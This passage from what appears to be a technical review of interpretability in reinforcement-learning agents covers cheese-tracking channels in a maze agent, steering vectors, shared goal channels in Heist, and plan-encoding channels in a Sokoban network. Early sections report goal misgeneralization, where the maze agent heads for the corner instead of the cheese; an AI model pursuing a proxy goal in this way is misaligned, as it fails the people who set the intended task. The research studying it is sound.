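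The eleven channels were picked by eye, so the count may be too low. Inspection could have missed a channel with a faint or diffuse response to cheese, or a direction that mixes many channels, none of which looks like a map of the cheese by itself. Finding such mixtures takes a trained probe or an analysis of the weights, which is easier in a later maze agent with bilinear layers. The experiments support the claim that these eleven channels carry the location of the cheese, but they don't show that the network favours single channels over mixtures, because looking at individual channels can't reveal a mixture.

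A follow-up on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, selected channels more systematically. It compared activations for two mazes that differed in a single wall, which determined whether the path to the cheese led up or right. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 differed greatly between the two mazes. The sum of its activations over the whole map was high when the path led up, and the sum for channel 73 was high when the path led right.

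In mazes with the cheese in the training region, the cheese was almost always to the right when the agent was at a decision square and channel 73's activations summed to more than 30. With the cheese outside that region, the agent still went right in 98% of such cases, but the cheese was to the right in only 33%. These channels evidently push the agent toward a particular move, whether it leads to the cheese or to the corner.

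Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that the channel affects behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, where going up rarely helps, the agent found the cheese 52% of the time with the edit and 40% without it. The edit helped in about 16% of the mazes and hurt in 3.5%.

Halfway through the network, the position of a high value in channel 55 indicates where an object is. By the last convolutional layer, the total activity of channel 121 indicates how strongly the network favours going up. The position of this activity adds little information, because high values occur only around the mouse. Representing an object's location therefore requires a map of scores, while the preference for going up requires only one number, which a tiled channel direction can supply.

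All of these channel results come from one trained network. In a later behavioural study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 convolutional maze agents to seek coloured shapes, most of them on two targets in succession, and then offered each agent pairs of objects in new mazes. They fitted one score per object for each agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences this consistent are a reason to look for an internal representation of them, but behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether each preference has its own channel.

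### Several targets in the same channels

The mouse had only one kind of object to find, but Heist, another Procgen game, has four. The agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks and then reaches a gem. Researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers on this game for about 800 million steps, until it almost always succeeded, and looked for channels that specialize in one target.

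They first built a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At each step of the agent's walk, they ran the network four times, changing only the object, which was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. In the third and fourth convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, and their average activations rose and fell together along the walk, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931. The objects differed in how strongly they activated these shared channels, so the level of activation identified the object, whereas in the cheese network the channel itself did.

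If the activation level identifies the target, shifting it should change the target. The researchers placed the four objects in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks and added one constant to every activation in a layer. This adds a whole-map direction, made by repeating the channel direction (1, 1, …, 1) at every position. Without an edit, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to the fourth layer made it take the green key first in 94%, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. The agent could still navigate the maze after these edits.

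The proposed explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. In one episode, the average of channel 18 in the fourth layer rose from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. If so, adding a positive constant would imitate a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This accounts for the result with the green key but not the result with the red key, which should require an even larger positive shift but came from a negative one. The researchers had no firm explanation for the red key result.

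A second intervention gives stronger evidence because it uses values from the network's normal range, whereas most successful attempts to attract the agent with a high value at a single position required activations above the 99.9th percentile of that range. The researchers set activations to zero in three of the four arms, and the agent went to the remaining arm in every trial. When they shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the edited arms. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce these effects. In Heist, as in the cheese maze, editing a place on the map therefore changes how the agent treats that place.

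Linear probes could still identify the current target, with 99.3% accuracy in the third layer. This is compatible with shared channels because a linear classifier can divide a single line of activation levels into one interval per object. But a larger projection onto a direction can mean a different key here, so it would be wrong to read it in the usual way, as more of one concept.

The two networks differ in depth, game and training as well as in number of goals, so the number of goals may not explain why one has dedicated goal channels and the other has channels shared between goals. Most of the Heist results also come from a single saved checkpoint. The details of individual channels changed between checkpoints, but the negative marking of unvisited regions persisted.

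## Adding and subtracting whole maps to steer the maze agent

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse using a whole layer's activations, without choosing any channels. In the layer that contains the cheese-tracking channels, they subtracted the activation tensor for one maze from the tensor for another and added the difference back while the agent ran. Each difference is a direction in the layer's full activation space.

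### Two difference maps

Let A(m, c, p) be the tensor for a maze with walls m, cheese on square c and the mouse on square p. Let p₀ be the mouse's starting square, and write ∅ when there is no cheese. The *cheese vector* is

v_cheese = A(m, c, p₀) − A(m, ∅, p₀)

At every later step, the edit adds this fixed tensor to the layer, multiplied by a coefficient α:

A′(m, c, p) = A(m, c, p) + α v_cheese

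The main tests add the vector (α = 1) or subtract it (α = −1). Turner, a co-author of the paper, writes in a separate post that the team chose the layer by subtracting the vector at every available layer and keeping the layer that gave interesting results. Steering at other layers therefore probably has less effect.

The *top-right vector* came from a colleague's observation that the agent heads for the top right more often when it can get closer to the actual corner of the image. Turner opened a corridor to that corner. If m′ is the maze with the corridor, then

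v_corner = A(m′, c, p₀) − A(m, c, p₀)

Turner's post gives this definition, and the paper's appendix subtracts in the same order. The formula in the paper's main text is A(m, c, p₀) − A(m′, ∅, p₀), which reverses the order and removes the cheese from m′. This equals −v_corner plus the cheese vector of m′, so adding it would subtract the top-right vector and add a cheese vector. The main-text formula is probably an error, because neither edit had much effect in the tests.

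### Results at the decision squares

Mini and colleagues applied the edits in 100 mazes and recorded the action probabilities at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of stepping towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03, while adding it changed almost nothing. Adding the top-right vector made a step towards the corner more likely, but subtracting it didn't make one less likely. A random tensor with entries of similar size made the agent's moves incoherent, so the effects don't come merely from disturbing the layer.

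The strength of the edit mattered less than one might expect. In one maze, Turner found that half the top-right vector had a slight effect and the whole vector had a strong one. Ten times the vector left most of the agent's choices intact, but at twenty times the agent started going down and left. The edit often had no effect in small mazes.

Turner also repeated the cheese experiment on the other networks from the same training series, which differ in how widely the cheese was spread during training. He judged from plots of the action probabilities that subtracting the vector worked in every network whose agent detours to reach cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the 2×2 network and less clean for the 14×14 one. In the 6×6 network, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in the one maze he describes.

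### What a linear concept would predict

If the log-odds of stepping towards the cheese, ln(p/(1 − p)), were a linear function w · A + b of the tensor A, adding αv would change them by the same amount, α(w · v), in every maze and at every square. The same applies to stepping towards the corner. The table compares these predictions with the results.

| Edit | Prediction for an ideal linear concept | Result |
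|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Less cheese-seeking | Large drop |
| Add the cheese vector | An equal and opposite change in log-odds | Almost no change |
| Add the top-right vector | More attraction to the corner | Clear rise |
| Subtract the top-right vector | An equal and opposite change in log-odds | No drop |
| Subtract a cheese vector from another maze | Same effect wherever the cheese is | Works if the cheese is within about two squares of its old place |
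| Subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector | Sum of the two effects | Both effects appear |

The agent's existing tendency to go for the cheese is unlikely to explain why adding the vector showed no effect, even though probabilities can't exceed 1. A fall from 0.81 to 0.03 is a drop of 4.9 in log-odds. An equal rise would take a maze from 0.81 to 0.998, which might be easy to miss, but it would take one from 0.20 to 0.97. The agent fails to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of mazes with a decision square, so there was room for an increase.

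The two edits that work are weaker evidence for linearity than they look. At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector gives

A(m, c, p₀) − v_cheese = A(m, ∅, p₀)

This is the tensor for the same maze without cheese, and the equation holds in any network, however it represents cheese. Turner argues that the edit isn't trivial, because the vector is computed with the mouse at its starting square and the mouse then moves. But at this depth the cheese and the mouse can each influence only about 100 of the 256 positions in each channel. If the cheese is more than about 16 maze squares, horizontally or vertically, from both the mouse and its starting square, no position responds to both cheese and mouse, so the subtraction still reproduces the cheese-free tensor exactly. At shorter distances it is an approximation, which may be why Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector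 often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but not in every maze.

Adding the top-right vector likewise turns the tensor for m into the tensor for m′, at least at the start. Both successful edits therefore come close to giving the network the activations that a different picture would have produced. The two failed edits don't correspond to any such picture. Adding the cheese vector where the maze already has cheese amounts to putting a second piece on the same square, and subtracting the top-right vector amounts to removing a corridor that doesn't exist. These two edits test whether the later layers extrapolate along the direction, which they mostly fail to do in this network.

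On this account, the asymmetry depends on the maze rather than the vector. Adding the cheese vector to a maze without cheese should attract the agent. At the starting square, this follows from the algebra whenever real cheese would attract it. Likewise, subtracting the top-right vector from the maze with the corridor should weaken the pull of the corner. Mini and colleagues report neither test, although their hand-made edits to the cheese-tracking channels did attract the agent in mazes without cheese.

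### Saturation or rectified units?

Saturation may explain why pushing further along a direction has no effect. The later layers may respond to evidence of cheese only up to some level, so stronger evidence adds nothing if the network already detects the cheese well. This was roughly the team's own guess.

Rectified units could produce the same result with a sharp threshold. The next block of the network begins by replacing negative values with zero, written max(0, z). Suppose an activation h is 0.6 at the cheese and 0 elsewhere, and a later unit computes max(0, 0.6 − h), so that it responds to the absence of cheese. At the cheese, the unit outputs 0. Subtracting 0.6 from h raises the output to 0.6, but adding 0.6 leaves it at 0. For the corridor, a unit could compute max(0, h), where h is now an activation that is 0 in the original maze. Adding to h raises the output, but subtracting from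 it has no effect. Two ordinary units can therefore reproduce both asymmetries even if the layer before them represents each concept along a line.

Nobody tested either explanation directly, and the evidence doesn't decide between them. Adding the cheese vector worked in at least one maze for the 6×6 network, which has the same architecture as the 5×5 one. Rectified units therefore don't force the asymmetry, which must depend on the weights each network learned. The single-activation edit also worked better at about nine times channel 55's usual value than near that value, so the channel's influence doesn't simply stop increasing at its normal level. But an edit to one activation may need the larger value to make up for the channels it leaves unchanged.

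### Location inside the vector

Transfer between mazes is a better test of linearity, because when the walls differ, the subtraction no longer reproduces a tensor the network actually produces. Subtracting a cheese vector from one maze made the agent ignore cheese on the same square of a maze with different walls. The cheese's contribution to the layer must therefore be roughly the same whatever the walls. But the vector worked only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original place. Mini and colleagues describe these results as qualitative, based on looking at individual mazes.

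This limit is expected for a whole-map direction taken from a single board. Two maze squares are about 1.3 positions on the 16×16 grid, and the cheese produces a patch of activity several positions wide, so a slightly displaced vector still cancels much of the patch. When the displacement is larger, the vector subtracts cheese activity where there is none. Of the three explanations, the team tested only the one that location is built into the vector. It explains the limited transfer but can't explain the asymmetry, which appears even when the vector and the cheese come from the same maze.

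The top-right vector seems to transfer more widely, but it may carry a location too. Turner took the vector from one maze and used it to draw the agent to the top-right corner of another. In a third maze, the agent tended to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from a very small maze drew the agent to the centre of a large one. Small mazes sit in the middle of the image with walls around them, so the corridor that produced this vector was probably near the middle of the grid. If so, the vector pulls the agent towards a particular place on the map, which is the top-right corner only when the two mazes are of similar size.

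People disputed from the start whether such edits change what the agent wants or what it perceives. In the comments on Mini and colleagues' original post, one reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it could encode where the cheese is. A respondent answered that a motivation is a part of the computation that attracts the agent to a target which tracks the cheese, so moving the target counts as changing the motivation. The reader objected that editing beliefs wouldn't reliably control an agent that makes complicated plans, and the respondent conceded this. For the cheese vector, the perceptual reading fits better. It predicts that subtracting the vector hides cheese at one location, that adding it when the cheese is already visible does little, and that a vector computed from cheese at another location fails. A direction for wanting cheese in general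 would have worked wherever the cheese was.

### Combining the two vectors

Mini and colleagues also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and they were surprised that the edits didn't interfere with each other.

Part of the explanation may be that the two vectors change different positions. The cheese vector is zero at every position that the cheese can't influence, and the top-right vector is zero far from the new corridor. When the cheese is far from the corner, the two vectors have no non-zero entries in common, so they are orthogonal even if they use the same channels, as the corner and centre directions were in the earlier 3×3 example. The result shows that later layers can combine edits in two different places, but not that "cheese" and "corner" have separate channel directions. Placing the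 cheese beside the corridor would be a harder test, because the edits would then overlap.

### Moving the map and keeping only its channels

A direct test of the two units would use the same cheese vector in three ways in a maze where the cheese has moved. The first is to subtract the original vector, which should fail once the cheese is more than a few squares away. The next is to shift the whole difference map by p columns and q rows so that it lies over the new cheese:

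v_shift(x, y) = v_cheese(x − p, y − q)

A maze square is 0.64 of an activation position wide, so the two grids don't line up exactly. Moving the cheese by 11 squares works well because 11 × 0.64 is 7.04, which is nearly seven whole positions. It also helps to keep the cheese away from the edges, where padding changes the activations.

The last version keeps only a channel direction d, the 128 numbers of v_cheese at the cheese's position. It subtracts md, where m is a map that sets the strength at each position around the new cheese. The patch can have any shape, but the mixture of channels must be the same throughout. If this works as well as a cheese vector newly computed for the new maze, a single channel direction is enough to remove the cheese. If the shifted map works but this version doesn't, the representation moves with the cheese but needs different mixtures of channels at neighbouring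 positions. If neither works but the new vector does, the network represents cheese differently in different parts of the image.

Varying α from −2 to 2, in mazes with and without cheese, would test the explanations for the asymmetry. If saturation is the cause, the effect should level off gradually. A single rectified unit would produce a sharp bend, but many such units with different thresholds would also produce a gradual curve. If the curve is gradual, the researcher would therefore have to record the later units directly to tell these explanations apart.

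### Steering vectors in later agents

An edit can change an agent's activations without visibly changing its behaviour when one action already has a very high probability. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft agent that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. Disabling the output of a single attention head changed the agent's actions only when the agent was uncertain. When facing a tree, for example, it often attacks with a probability above 99.99%.

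A more basic problem with making a steering vector from a difference between activations is that the activations may be identical when the agent makes its choice. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, trained a small non-convolutional network to reach a goal by either of two routes. They averaged its activations over trips along each route and added the difference between the averages to the network's activations. The probability of taking the upper route was 0.43 without the edit and 0.41 with it. Both trips have the same observation at the fork, so the activations there are the same too, and the difference comes only from squares that the agent reaches after it has chosen. The maze vectors avoid this problem because they compare two pictures, but they can capture only differences that a researcher can draw in the maze.

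Poupart and colleagues build their vector from gradients instead:

v = average of (G − b) ∇_h log π(a | o)

Here a is the action taken after observation o, G is the reward that followed and b is a typical reward. The gradient ∇_h log π(a | o) is the direction of change in the activations that most increases the probability of that action. Adding v therefore favours actions that earned more reward than usual. In the two-route task, adding v raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82, and steering in the other direction raised the probability of the lower route from 0.57 to 0.83. These effects did not show the asymmetry of the maze vectors.

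They also tested Maia, a chess network that predicts human moves, with separate vectors for three tactics: forks, pins and skewers. Each vector used 40 puzzles. One vector alone multiplied the probability of the correct move by about 1.5 on average, and all three together by about 2.2. If the tactics had independent directions, adding the other two vectors would leave the gain on forks unchanged. The extra gain suggests that the vectors share something, perhaps a general preference for tactical moves.

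Judging by their storage size, these appear to be channel directions. Each tactic takes 64 numbers per block of the network, whereas a whole map with 64 channels on a chessboard would take 4,096. The 64 numbers could instead be one per square of the board, but the sizes of the other methods in the comparison also fit 64 channels. If they are channel directions, one set of channel weights repeated on every square was enough to steer the network in positions where the tactic could occur anywhere on the board. Poupart and colleagues caution that such an effect doesn't by itself show what a vector means inside the network.

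## Single channels or mixed directions: what the weights show

A linear probe for a Sokoban agent's planned moves has a weight for every channel, so the direction it finds is almost always a mixture of channels, even if the agent stores the plan in one channel and the others are only correlated with it. Inspecting channels one at a time, as was done with the cheese-tracking channels, has the opposite bias because it can't reveal a mixture. The network's own weights help check both methods because they show which channels the later layers use.

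### When the axes matter

A basis is *privileged* if the architecture treats its axes, such as single channels, differently from mixtures of them. A network with no nonlinear step has no such basis. Let W₁ produce the hidden activations h from the input, and let W₂ read them. For any invertible matrix M,

W₂ h = (W₂ M⁻¹)(M h)

A second network with weights M W₁ and W₂ M⁻¹ therefore gives the same outputs, although each of its channels is a mixture of the first network's channels. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that a single neuron in such a network could represent any feature.

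A rectifier breaks this equivalence. It turns h = (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate h by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the rectifier leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). So it matters which features lie along the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes the neurons of convolutional networks as a privileged basis for this reason, and gives the transformer residual stream as an example of a representation without one.

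Like a rectifier, the gates of a DRC make the channels a privileged basis, because they apply σ or tanh to each entry separately and multiply entries of the same channel. Reordering the channels still changes nothing. Flipping a channel's sign, together with the weights that write and read it, also changes nothing except at the max-pooling step. A planned move can therefore appear as a strongly negative value, as it does in several channels of the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues study. That agent's encoder, by contrast, has no privileged basis, because it is purely linear and the gates read its output through further convolutions. Any invertible mixture of its channels would work equally well, so Taufeeque and colleagues merge the encoder with the gate kernels instead of interpreting its channels.

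A privileged basis makes a network more likely to align concepts with its channels, but doesn't guarantee it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) replaced the usual activation functions with ones that privilege different axes, and the activations clustered around the new axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers trained from different random starting points. Their neurons matched better than arbitrary mixtures did, and the match worsened gradually as the experimenters rotated one network's activations. The alignment in these networks is partial, so researchers have to check whether a given policy network stores a particular concept in single channels.

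### Sorting the 96 channels of a Sokoban agent

Taufeeque and colleagues sorted all 96 hidden-state channels of their DRC (32 in each layer) by hand. Twenty are box-movement channels, each of which marks the squares from which the agent will push a box in one direction. Ten do the same for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine two or more directions. These 59 are the *path channels*. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark targets, eight represent the next action, and 21 have no label because no pattern was apparent.

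Two channels in the middle layer show how the weights connect channels with related labels. Channel 17 goes negative where a box will move down, and channel 18 goes positive where the agent will move down. The kernels from channel 17 to channel 18 shift the map up by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down.

The change of sign comes from the gates. In this DRC the output gate passes through tanh instead of σ, so it can be negative. Taufeeque and colleagues found positive weights into the new memory content and the output gate, and negative weights into the input gate. Suppose these weights are 2, 2 and −2, and the box channel is at −0.8. Ignoring the old memory,

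content = tanh(−1.6) = −0.92, output gate = −0.92, input gate = σ(1.6) = 0.83

h = −0.92 × tanh(−0.92 × 0.83) = 0.59

If the box channel were at +0.8, the input gate would be only 0.17 and h would be 0.14. With these weights, the agent channel responds strongly to one sign of a single box channel and weakly to the other. An arbitrary mixture of channels could not simply replace the box channel, because the gates act on each channel separately.

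To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues set the previous value of selected channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current observation and the unaltered channels. This erases the information those channels carried over but keeps their values within a fairly normal range. On medium-difficulty levels, erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the gap arises because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

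The experiment shows where the agent keeps information between steps. It is a poor measure of which channels affect behaviour, because the network can recompute some channels as needed. The eight next-action channels belong to the group whose memory hardly mattered, yet editing them directly changed the agent's action about 99% of the time.

### Do probes merely find correlates of the plan?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the linear probes earlier researchers trained to predict planned moves found a predictive representation, not a causal one. They think the probes put weight on path channels but also on channels that only correlate with the plan. As with the toy agent that walked towards a key, a probe can spread its weight over two copies of a signal when the network uses only one. If the copies are noisy, using both improves the probe's predictions. The probes were trained with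 a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights, but this doesn't solve the problem, because splitting a weight between two identical channels doesn't increase the penalty.

For evidence, they compared interventions. They edited the labelled channels to try to make the agent switch to a different move, and counted how often it did. The probe scores come from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, which studied the same network.

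| What the experimenters edited | Box movement | Agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Probe directions, best case | 82.5% ± 2.5 | 20.7% ± 0.7 |
| Probe directions, average | 49.3% ± 2.0 | 7.1% ± 0.3 |

In the best-case row, an edit counts as successful if the agent accepts any of the three alternative directions without pushing a box into an obvious dead end. The average row counts each direction separately. The best-case row is the fairer comparison because the channel scores also count any alternative move as a success. On that comparison, the channels have a large advantage for agent movement but only a small one for box movement, where the two uncertainty ranges overlap. Even with the labelled channels, the score for agent movement is low. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to the steps when the agent is pushing a box and those channels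 have no influence.

The experiments differ in other ways too. The probes were trained and tested on hard levels, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues use medium ones unless they state otherwise. The size of the edit differs as well. If p holds a probe's weights, the earlier paper makes the smallest change that raises the score p · h to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − p · h) p / |p|²

With p = (1, 1), h = (0, 0) and α = 2, this adds 1 to each channel. Anything added to a channel the plan doesn't use is wasted, or harmful if that channel has another function. Increasing α would compensate for the waste, but in the earlier paper, high values made the agent act randomly.

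The probes may also have scored lower because most of this network's channels are slightly out of line with the board, so that the value for one square sits on a neighbouring one. By Taufeeque and colleagues' estimates, only 25 of the 96 channels line up exactly. Among the 20 box-movement channels, 16 are shifted, including all eight for up and left. The earlier probes read every channel at the same square, so for upward and leftward pushes they must rely on entries that belong to neighbouring squares or on other channels that vary with the plan. This could lead them to use correlates. A 3×3 probe could largely avoid the problem, since all but one of the shifts are at most one square in each direction. The lower scores may therefore be due to the shape of the probe as much as to linear probing.

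The results suggest that the box probe's direction partly overlaps with the channels the network uses. Edits with the probe often redirected the agent, so "predictive, not causal" is too strong a description. A direct test would remove the probe's weights on all but the path channels and repeat the edits at the same strength. If Taufeeque and colleagues are right, the trimmed probe should predict slightly worse but steer the agent better.

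### How reliable are the labels?

People labeled the channels by watching them while the agent played. To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reconstruct each channel's activations with a linear regression, after correcting for the shifts. The regression used five features of the current board, such as the positions of boxes and targets, and twelve features of future moves. The table gives the average correlation between the reconstructed and actual activations, with and without the future-move features.

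| Group | Channels | Current board only | With future moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | 21% | 66% |
| Agent movement and next action | 18 | 13% | 51% |
| Combined path | 29 | 23% | 48% |
| Targets and other objects | 8 | 71% | 77% |
| No label | 21 | 16% | 40% |

Including future moves raises the correlation substantially for the path channels and only slightly for the channels that mark objects, as expected from their labels. But it also raises the correlation for the 21 unlabelled channels by about 25 percentage points, as much as for the combined path channels. Some of these unlabelled channels probably carry part of the plan in a form that people didn't recognize, so the boundary between path channels and the rest is less sharp than the counts suggest. Even for box-movement channels, a correlation of 66% accounts for less than half of the variance. Taufeeque and colleagues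 regard the correlations as lower bounds, because simple yes-or-no features can't represent a plan that is still forming or an alternative that the agent later rejects.

Their notes on individual channels also show that a channel can carry several concepts. Channel 13 of the middle layer responds mainly to rightward box moves, but channel 8 of the same layer has one sign for downward box moves and the opposite sign for both downward agent moves and upward box moves. The network also has three to six box-movement channels for each direction, partly because it represents near and distant moves in separate channels. A probe for "push right" may therefore combine several channels because the network spreads the concept across them.

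Mixing channels seems to add little when predicting the next action. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found that the best single channels predicted this action about as well as linear probes that used every channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues also automated the labelling to apply it to four more networks trained from different random seeds. For each channel, they tried every direction, both signs and a range of spatial shifts. They accepted a label if the channel ranked a random square with the planned move above a random square without it more than 95% of the time. In the original network, they found 31 box-movement and 7 agent-movement channels this way, compared with 20 and 10 by inspection. In the four new networks, they found 21 to 28 box-movement and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels.

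Single channels therefore predict moves in more than one training run. However, the automatic labels test only whether channels predict moves, and the intervention scores come only from the original network. For the other four networks, the evidence that they use these channels is that their weights contain similar kernels for extending plans from square to square.

### Tracing a probe back to its filters

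In an ordinary convolutional network, rectifiers make it hard to tell which earlier weights produce the direction a probe finds. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) remove this obstacle by replacing each rectified convolution with the product of two linear convolutions, which makes the layer *bilinear*. Agents built this way performed about as well as a simplified standard network on four Procgen games, including Maze and Heist.

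Let p be the patch of input activations around one position, written as a single list. With 32 input channels and a 3×3 patch, it has 288 entries. Leaving out offsets, output channel k is the product of two weighted sums:

out_k = (U_k · p)(V_k · p) = pᵀ B_k p, where B_k = ½(U_k V_kᵀ + V_k U_kᵀ)

The matrix B_k lists how strongly each pair of input activations contributes. Now let u be a channel direction in the output, such as one that a probe has found. Its score is the weighted sum of the output channels, so the matrices simply add:

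u · out = pᵀ Q p, where Q = Σ_k u_k B_k

Because Q is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors f_i of length one, with eigenvalues λ_i, and the score splits into separate squares:

u · out = Σ_i λ_i (f_i · p)²

Each f_i has the shape of a convolution kernel, and Oozeer and colleagues call it an *eigenfilter*. Filters with positive eigenvalues raise the probe's score, and those with negative eigenvalues lower it. The sum is exact for every input, so it describes the layer without any recorded activations.

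For example, if a channel multiplies two activations, p₁ and p₂, its eigenfilters are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. For p = (3, 2), the channel outputs 6. Multiplying each eigenvalue by the squared projection of p onto its eigenfilter gives 6.25 and −0.25, which sum to 6.

A whole-map probe needs one more step, because u must be a single channel direction. Oozeer and colleagues apply singular value decomposition, which rewrites the weights as a sum of channel directions s_j, each with its own spatial mask m_j:

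W(x, y) = Σ_j σ_j m_j(x, y) s_j

Any whole-map direction can be built from these masked channel directions. The singular values σ_j give their sizes, and each s_j can serve as u in the decomposition above.

### What the bilinear maze agent showed

Oozeer and colleagues trained probes to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese at one fixed position from 2,000 mazes without cheese. They measured the F1 score, which is high only when a probe finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. Probes on the outputs of the residual blocks scored about 99% or higher, but so did a probe on the first convolution, where the cheese's colour may be enough to detect it. These scores provide little evidence about the agent's goal, and because the cheese never moved, the directions the probes learned may be specific to that position.

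The largest component of the decomposed probe accounted for only 30% of the variance in its weights, and it took 16 components to reach 90%. If the probe had found one channel direction with a spatial mask, one component would have been enough. So the probe direction mixes channels, and the mix varies by position. This doesn't prove that the agent's representation is equally complicated, because a probe can give large weights to activations that hardly vary, and a patch of cheese activity may involve different channels at its centre and its edges. Testing the probe with only its first component would show whether the other 15 matter for detecting the cheese.

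They then traced the first component to the filters that produce it. The strongest positive eigenfilter responded to the cheese but also to other patterns in the maze. The strongest negative one cancelled the response to those other patterns but not to the cheese, so the pair works as a clean cheese detector even though neither filter is one alone. For example, suppose their eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and their responses are 2 and 2 at a wall but 3 and 1 at the cheese. Each response is squared and multiplied by its eigenvalue, so the combined score is 4 − 4 = 0 at the wall and 9 − 1 = 8 at the cheese.

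Oozeer and colleagues also argue that single channels are an uninformative basis, because each has only two non-zero eigenvalues while the probe's directions have many. But this difference follows from the algebra, whatever the agent has learned. One channel is a product of two weighted sums, so its matrix can have at most two non-zero eigenvalues, and a mixture of channels can have two for each channel in it. Keeping two eigenfilters per channel therefore removed nothing of substance, and the agent recovered its full performance, as expected. Keeping only one per channel in every convolution is a more informative test, and in that case the agent still solved the mazes but made some wrong turns.

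The paper describes the cheese probe as causally relevant, but its ablations remove eigenfilters of output channels and actions, not those of the cheese probe. The decomposition shows how the weights produce the probe's direction, but not whether later layers use it. It may also miss much of what the probe detects, because each residual block copies its input forward and adds the bilinear output. Probes on the bilinear outputs alone scored between 0% and 69%, so most of the information about the cheese seems to travel through the copied input.

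The evidence that the agent uses mixed directions is stronger for actions. When Oozeer and colleagues kept only one eigenvector for each action in the final bilinear layer, the agent still solved nearly all the mazes. Each eigenvector combines many activations, and the agent's behaviour depends on these combinations.

Results from bilinear agents may not carry over to ordinary ones. An ordinary agent applies a rectifier to each channel before the next convolution, which favors aligning concepts with single channels. Bilinear convolutions take linear combinations of the channels and then multiply the results, so they favor this alignment less.

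### Logical descriptions of single neurons

People can also describe single units in policies without spatial maps. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied small fully connected networks that play blackjack or land a simulated spacecraft. They started from yes-or-no concepts, such as "the player's cards add up to 17" or "the left leg touches the ground", and combined up to five of them with "and", "or" and "not". For each neuron, they searched for the formula that best matched the states in which the neuron was active. They measured fit as the number of states where the neuron was active and the formula was true, divided by the number where at least one of these held.

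One blackjack neuron matched "the player has 17 to 21" with a score of 0.92. At a total of 20 its activation was 2.04, and its output weights were 0.371 for taking no more cards and 0.157 for taking another. It therefore added 0.76 to the value of stopping and 0.32 to the value of continuing, in line with ordinary blackjack strategy. Other neurons fit less well; the best formula for one, which involved aces, high totals and the dealer's ten, scored 0.60.

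Jiang and colleagues tested the descriptions by changing the input. When they lowered the player's total from 20 to 14, the neuron switched off and the network took another card. But changing the total affects every neuron that depends on it, and a sensible player would take a card at 14 against the dealer's nine anyway. Switching off only this neuron while keeping the total at 20 would test its own contribution. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test by editing path channels without changing the board.

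The search also considers only single neurons, so its success can't show that neurons are better units than mixtures of them. With up to five concepts in a formula, even an arbitrary mixture might match one well. Running the same search on randomly rotated activations would provide the missing baseline. If the rotated units matched formulas just as well, the scores would reflect the flexibility of the formulas rather than anything special about single neurons.

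## How the readable plan changes over internal steps

A probe or a path channel shows the Sokoban agent's plan at one moment. The DRC updates its memory three times before every action, so the plan can change while the board stays the same. Tracking the plan across these updates, or ticks, shows where a path starts, how it lengthens and what makes the network drop it. It also tests whether a direction found at one tick represents the same concept at another.

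### A corridor that takes time to plan

Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first move is a mistake. A box and a target lie at the far end of a corridor, and a second target lies on the corridor's only entrance square. Another box stands beside the entrance, and the agent starts next to that box. Pushing it onto the entrance target takes one move, but this seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable.

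They decoded the plan with probes that predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square. In the published examples with a corridor of 14 squares, the plan after the third tick was to make the blocking push, and an agent that had to act immediately made it. Bush and colleagues also gave the agent *thinking steps*, extra steps in which it sees the same observation again and its chosen action has no effect. When the agent had five of these before acting, the decoded path grew backwards from the far box towards the entrance. Once the path reached the entrance target, the planned first move changed to one that pushes the nearby box aside, and the agent solved the level.

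Longer corridors took longer to plan. To solve at least half of the 80 levels at each length, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. This is expected if the path has to grow along the corridor before it can affect the first move. The path would then grow by roughly four squares per step, well below the architecture's limit, since the kernels could in principle carry information across about nine squares per step.

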